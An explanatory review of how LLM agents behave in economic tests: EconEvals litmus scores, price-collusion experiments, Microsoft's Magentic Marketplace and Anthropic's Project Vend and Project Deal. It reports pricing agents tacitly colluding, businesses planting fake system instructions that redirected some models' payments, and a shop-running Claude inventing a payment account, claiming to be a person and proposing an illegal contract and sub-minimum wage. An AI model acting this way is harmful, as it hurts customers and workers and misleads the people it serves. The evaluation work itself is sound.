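*EconEvals* includes what it calls litmus tests, in which a business has to weigh two goals and nobody can say which balance is correct. The litmus score describes how a model trades off the goals, and a reliability score describes how consistently it does so. A competency score shows how well the model does when it has only one goal. If a model can't equalise workers' pay even when that is its only goal, unequal pay in the litmus test isn't evidence that it prefers inequality.

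One test asks a model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. At an interest rate of 5% a year, compounded continuously, $100 now is worth $105.13 in a year, so an agent with that rate should take $100 now over $105 in a year, but wait for $106. The litmus score is the rate that best fits the model's choices. Reliability is 1 minus the average gap between how often the model waited and how often someone with exactly that rate would have. A model that chose by tossing a coin would have a reliability of 0.5. To measure competency, the researchers tell the model the user's interest rate and count its correct choices.

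In another test, the model assigns four workers to tasks for 30 rounds. Larger tasks pay more, and some workers are more productive than others. Revenue is highest when the more productive workers get the large tasks, and equalising pay lowers it by about 30%. A score of 0 means equal pay and 1 means maximum revenue. The table shows five of the 16 models tested.

| | Implied interest rate | Reliability | Competency | Revenue over equality | Reliability | Competency |
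|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Every model except Gemini 3 Pro leaned towards equal pay. Claude Opus 4.1 scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8 in every run, so a company that used it might get nearly equal pay one month and very unequal pay the next. The model's competency was high, so the reliability score showed an inconsistency that a test of skill would not have shown.

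Reliability in the pay test is hard to compare between models because its lowest possible value depends on a model's average score. Reliability equals 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores, and scores that average close to 0 can't vary much. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.01, so its reliability could not have been below about 0.90. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.19, so its reliability could not have been below about 0.6, and its actual reliability of 0.65 is nearly the worst possible.

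Giving the user one of 36 names in the interest-rate question barely changed the results, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation. But a name is a small change compared with the rewritten personas that strongly affected cooperation in other experiments. The Claude models also ran without extended reasoning, so their scores may not apply to an agent that uses it.

### Pricing agents that stop competing

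In a further litmus test, taken from an experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents compete on price. Each agent sets the price of a product that costs its firm $1 a unit, in each of 300 periods, and sees both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents are instructed to maximise long-run profit. They can't send each other messages and aren't told that their competitor is a machine.

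The experiment's demand formula gives the following results per period, with customers' gain calculated by the standard method for this kind of demand.

| | Price | Profit of each firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium of a single period | $1.47 | $22.30 | $71.50 |
| Price that maximises joint profit | $1.92 | $33.75 | $32.70 |

At the higher price, the firms together gain $22.90 and customers lose $38.80, a net loss of $15.90. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. If one of them cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66, it earns about $41 that period and the other earns about $20. Over many periods, the fear of retaliation can keep both prices high.

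Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 42 times with GPT-4 around the start of 2024. They used two versions of the instructions, one repeating that the agent should not do anything to undermine profit and the other mentioning that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the version that stressed profit led to higher prices and to joint profits close to the maximum. In some of those runs, prices exceeded the level that maximises joint profit, which reduces the firms' combined profit as well as harming customers.

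The agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war, or they may have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. To investigate, the researchers went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it continue. Its prices rose substantially, whereas inserting text about undercutting lowered them. This is better evidence than just reading a model's explanations, as is usually done, because it shows that the agent's notes affected what it did next.

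*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a related result for firms that choose how much of several goods to produce. The agents divided the market between them.

It's unclear how current models would behave. The litmus test scores prices from 0 (competitive) to 1 (maximum joint profit). GPT-4o scored 0.71, GPT-4.1 0.32, Claude Sonnet 4 0.14 and GPT-5 0.04. With the prices above, GPT-4o's score corresponds to about $1.79 and GPT-5's to about $1.49. These scores suggest a trend towards competition, but Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that GPT-5.2 also kept prices above the competitive level. They used a newer model, a higher reasoning setting and a different way of storing notes, any of which could explain the difference.

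Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.29 means little, because the model failed to settle on the best price in all three runs without a competitor.

An agent that keeps prices high may serve its owner well, so ranking pricing agents by profit would put the most collusive pairs near the top.

### A simulated market with search

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market, built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Unlike the agents in the pricing experiment, each customer's agent searches for restaurants or contractors and asks them questions. It then receives offers and pays.

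Suppose a customer wants tacos and live music and values the evening at $20. A restaurant that offers both for $9 leaves her $11 better off. One that charges $7 but has no music leaves her $7 worse off, because the researchers assign no value to a purchase that misses any requirement.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. With an ordinary search tool, the commercial models did worse, but still better than someone who always picked the cheapest business with the right menu.

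Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 lowered customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses filled up the agents' working memory and produced poor early offers, which the agents then accepted.

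Depending on the model and the kind of business, the agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues reported that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor. These rates don't measure how much money buyers lost, since a buyer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. But the agents' preference for first offers gives restaurants a reason to spend money on replying faster instead of on better food.

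Some businesses also cheated by including fake awards, warnings about competitors, or fake system instructions in their descriptions. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating business, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Games in which players can only name numbers can't test for this weakness.

### A shop run by Claude

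In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose what to stock, set prices, reordered goods and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, stacked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money, though Anthropic published a chart of its net worth and no total for the loss. Its net worth fell most after the model bought a batch of tungsten cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking the cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero, which staff could get free from a fridge next to the shop.

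A good pricing test might have predicted some of this, but other failures had little to do with calculating a price. For a while, the model told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It also spent part of two days insisting it was a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. In most games, the rules handle payment, buyers don't plead for discounts, and play is too short for an agent to forget a decision.

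The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better search, customer records and a display of what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks making the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped a great deal.

It found less benefit from a second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% after this agent was added, but refunds tripled, and the agent approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

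The new failures were legal mistakes, which no payoff table covers. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of 400 pounds of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The shopkeeper also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

A single shop can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for, but it can't show how common the failure is or whether a human shopkeeper would have done better with the same customers, many of whom were trying to trick the model for fun. It is also unclear why the second phase went better, because the model, tools and instructions had all changed, and Anthropic says that its staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Anthropic also developed the model and chose which incidents to report, although most of them are unflattering.

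### Real goods and randomly assigned agents

Project Deal, the market in which Claude models traded employees' belongings, supports firmer conclusions because Anthropic assigned the models at random in two of its four runs. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

People represented by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about two more deals than people represented by Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer's agent paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

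Most of this advantage came at someone else's expense. If the two effects are additive, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides of a sale would raise the price by only 23 cents. A customer therefore gains from a better agent mainly while the other side has a worse one. The extra deals, however, may have created value that would otherwise have been lost.

Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand.

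In the experiment, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent had judged his taste correctly after an interview of less than ten minutes, but it had no information about what he already owned. This mistake can't happen in a game that states what each item is worth to the player.

Random assignment shows that the model caused the differences in price, at least among these 69 volunteers. The volunteers were colleagues, each trading with $100 from their employer. Businesses competing for profit might exploit a weak agent much more.

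### Do scores carry over?

The accounts of the shop and the two marketplaces don't compare their results with scores from games. *EconEvals* describes predicting how a model behaves elsewhere as the gold standard for a litmus test, but leaves a full study of this for later. In its preliminary evidence, developers whose models favoured equal pay in the task also tended to have models that Americans rated as leaning further towards the Democratic Party. That comparison covers four developers and links one test to people's ratings of text, not to business results.

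At the hardest level of its business tasks, models rank similarly in procurement and scheduling, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation is only 0.43 between procurement and pricing and 0.50 between scheduling and pricing. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. GPT-4.1 came second in pricing and seventh in the other two tasks. Scores carry over unevenly even between these tasks, which share the same tools, feedback loop and number of periods, so there is little reason to expect a score from a one-move auction to predict how well a model runs a shop.

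Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, found that scores varied widely within a single task. Five mostly small models had to move money between a company's divisions after reading conflicting advice from its finance, technology, operations and marketing chiefs. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest on the scenarios with serious financial risk (83 out of 100) and lowest on those with the sharpest conflicts (39). Each model tried each of the 13 scenarios only once, so some of this variation is probably noise.

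Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have almost the same competency scores in the litmus tests, 1.00 against 0.98 for patience and 0.98 against 0.97 for pay. Someone using those scores to choose a model for Project Deal would have taken Haiku because it is cheaper, and then paid more for nearly everything. The reliability scores differ more, at 0.95 against 0.82 for patience and 0.98 against 0.67 for pay, so consistency may have been the better guide to how well the models traded. But with only two models to compare, almost any score that favours Opus would look like a good guide.

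A proper test would put perhaps 20 models through the same games, then have each one run the same simulated shop several times, with identical tools and customers. Each model needs several runs because a shop's profit can depend on one bad purchase, as it did with the tungsten cubes. With only one run per model, a low correlation between game scores and profits could mean either that the games measure the wrong skills or that the profits were mostly luck.
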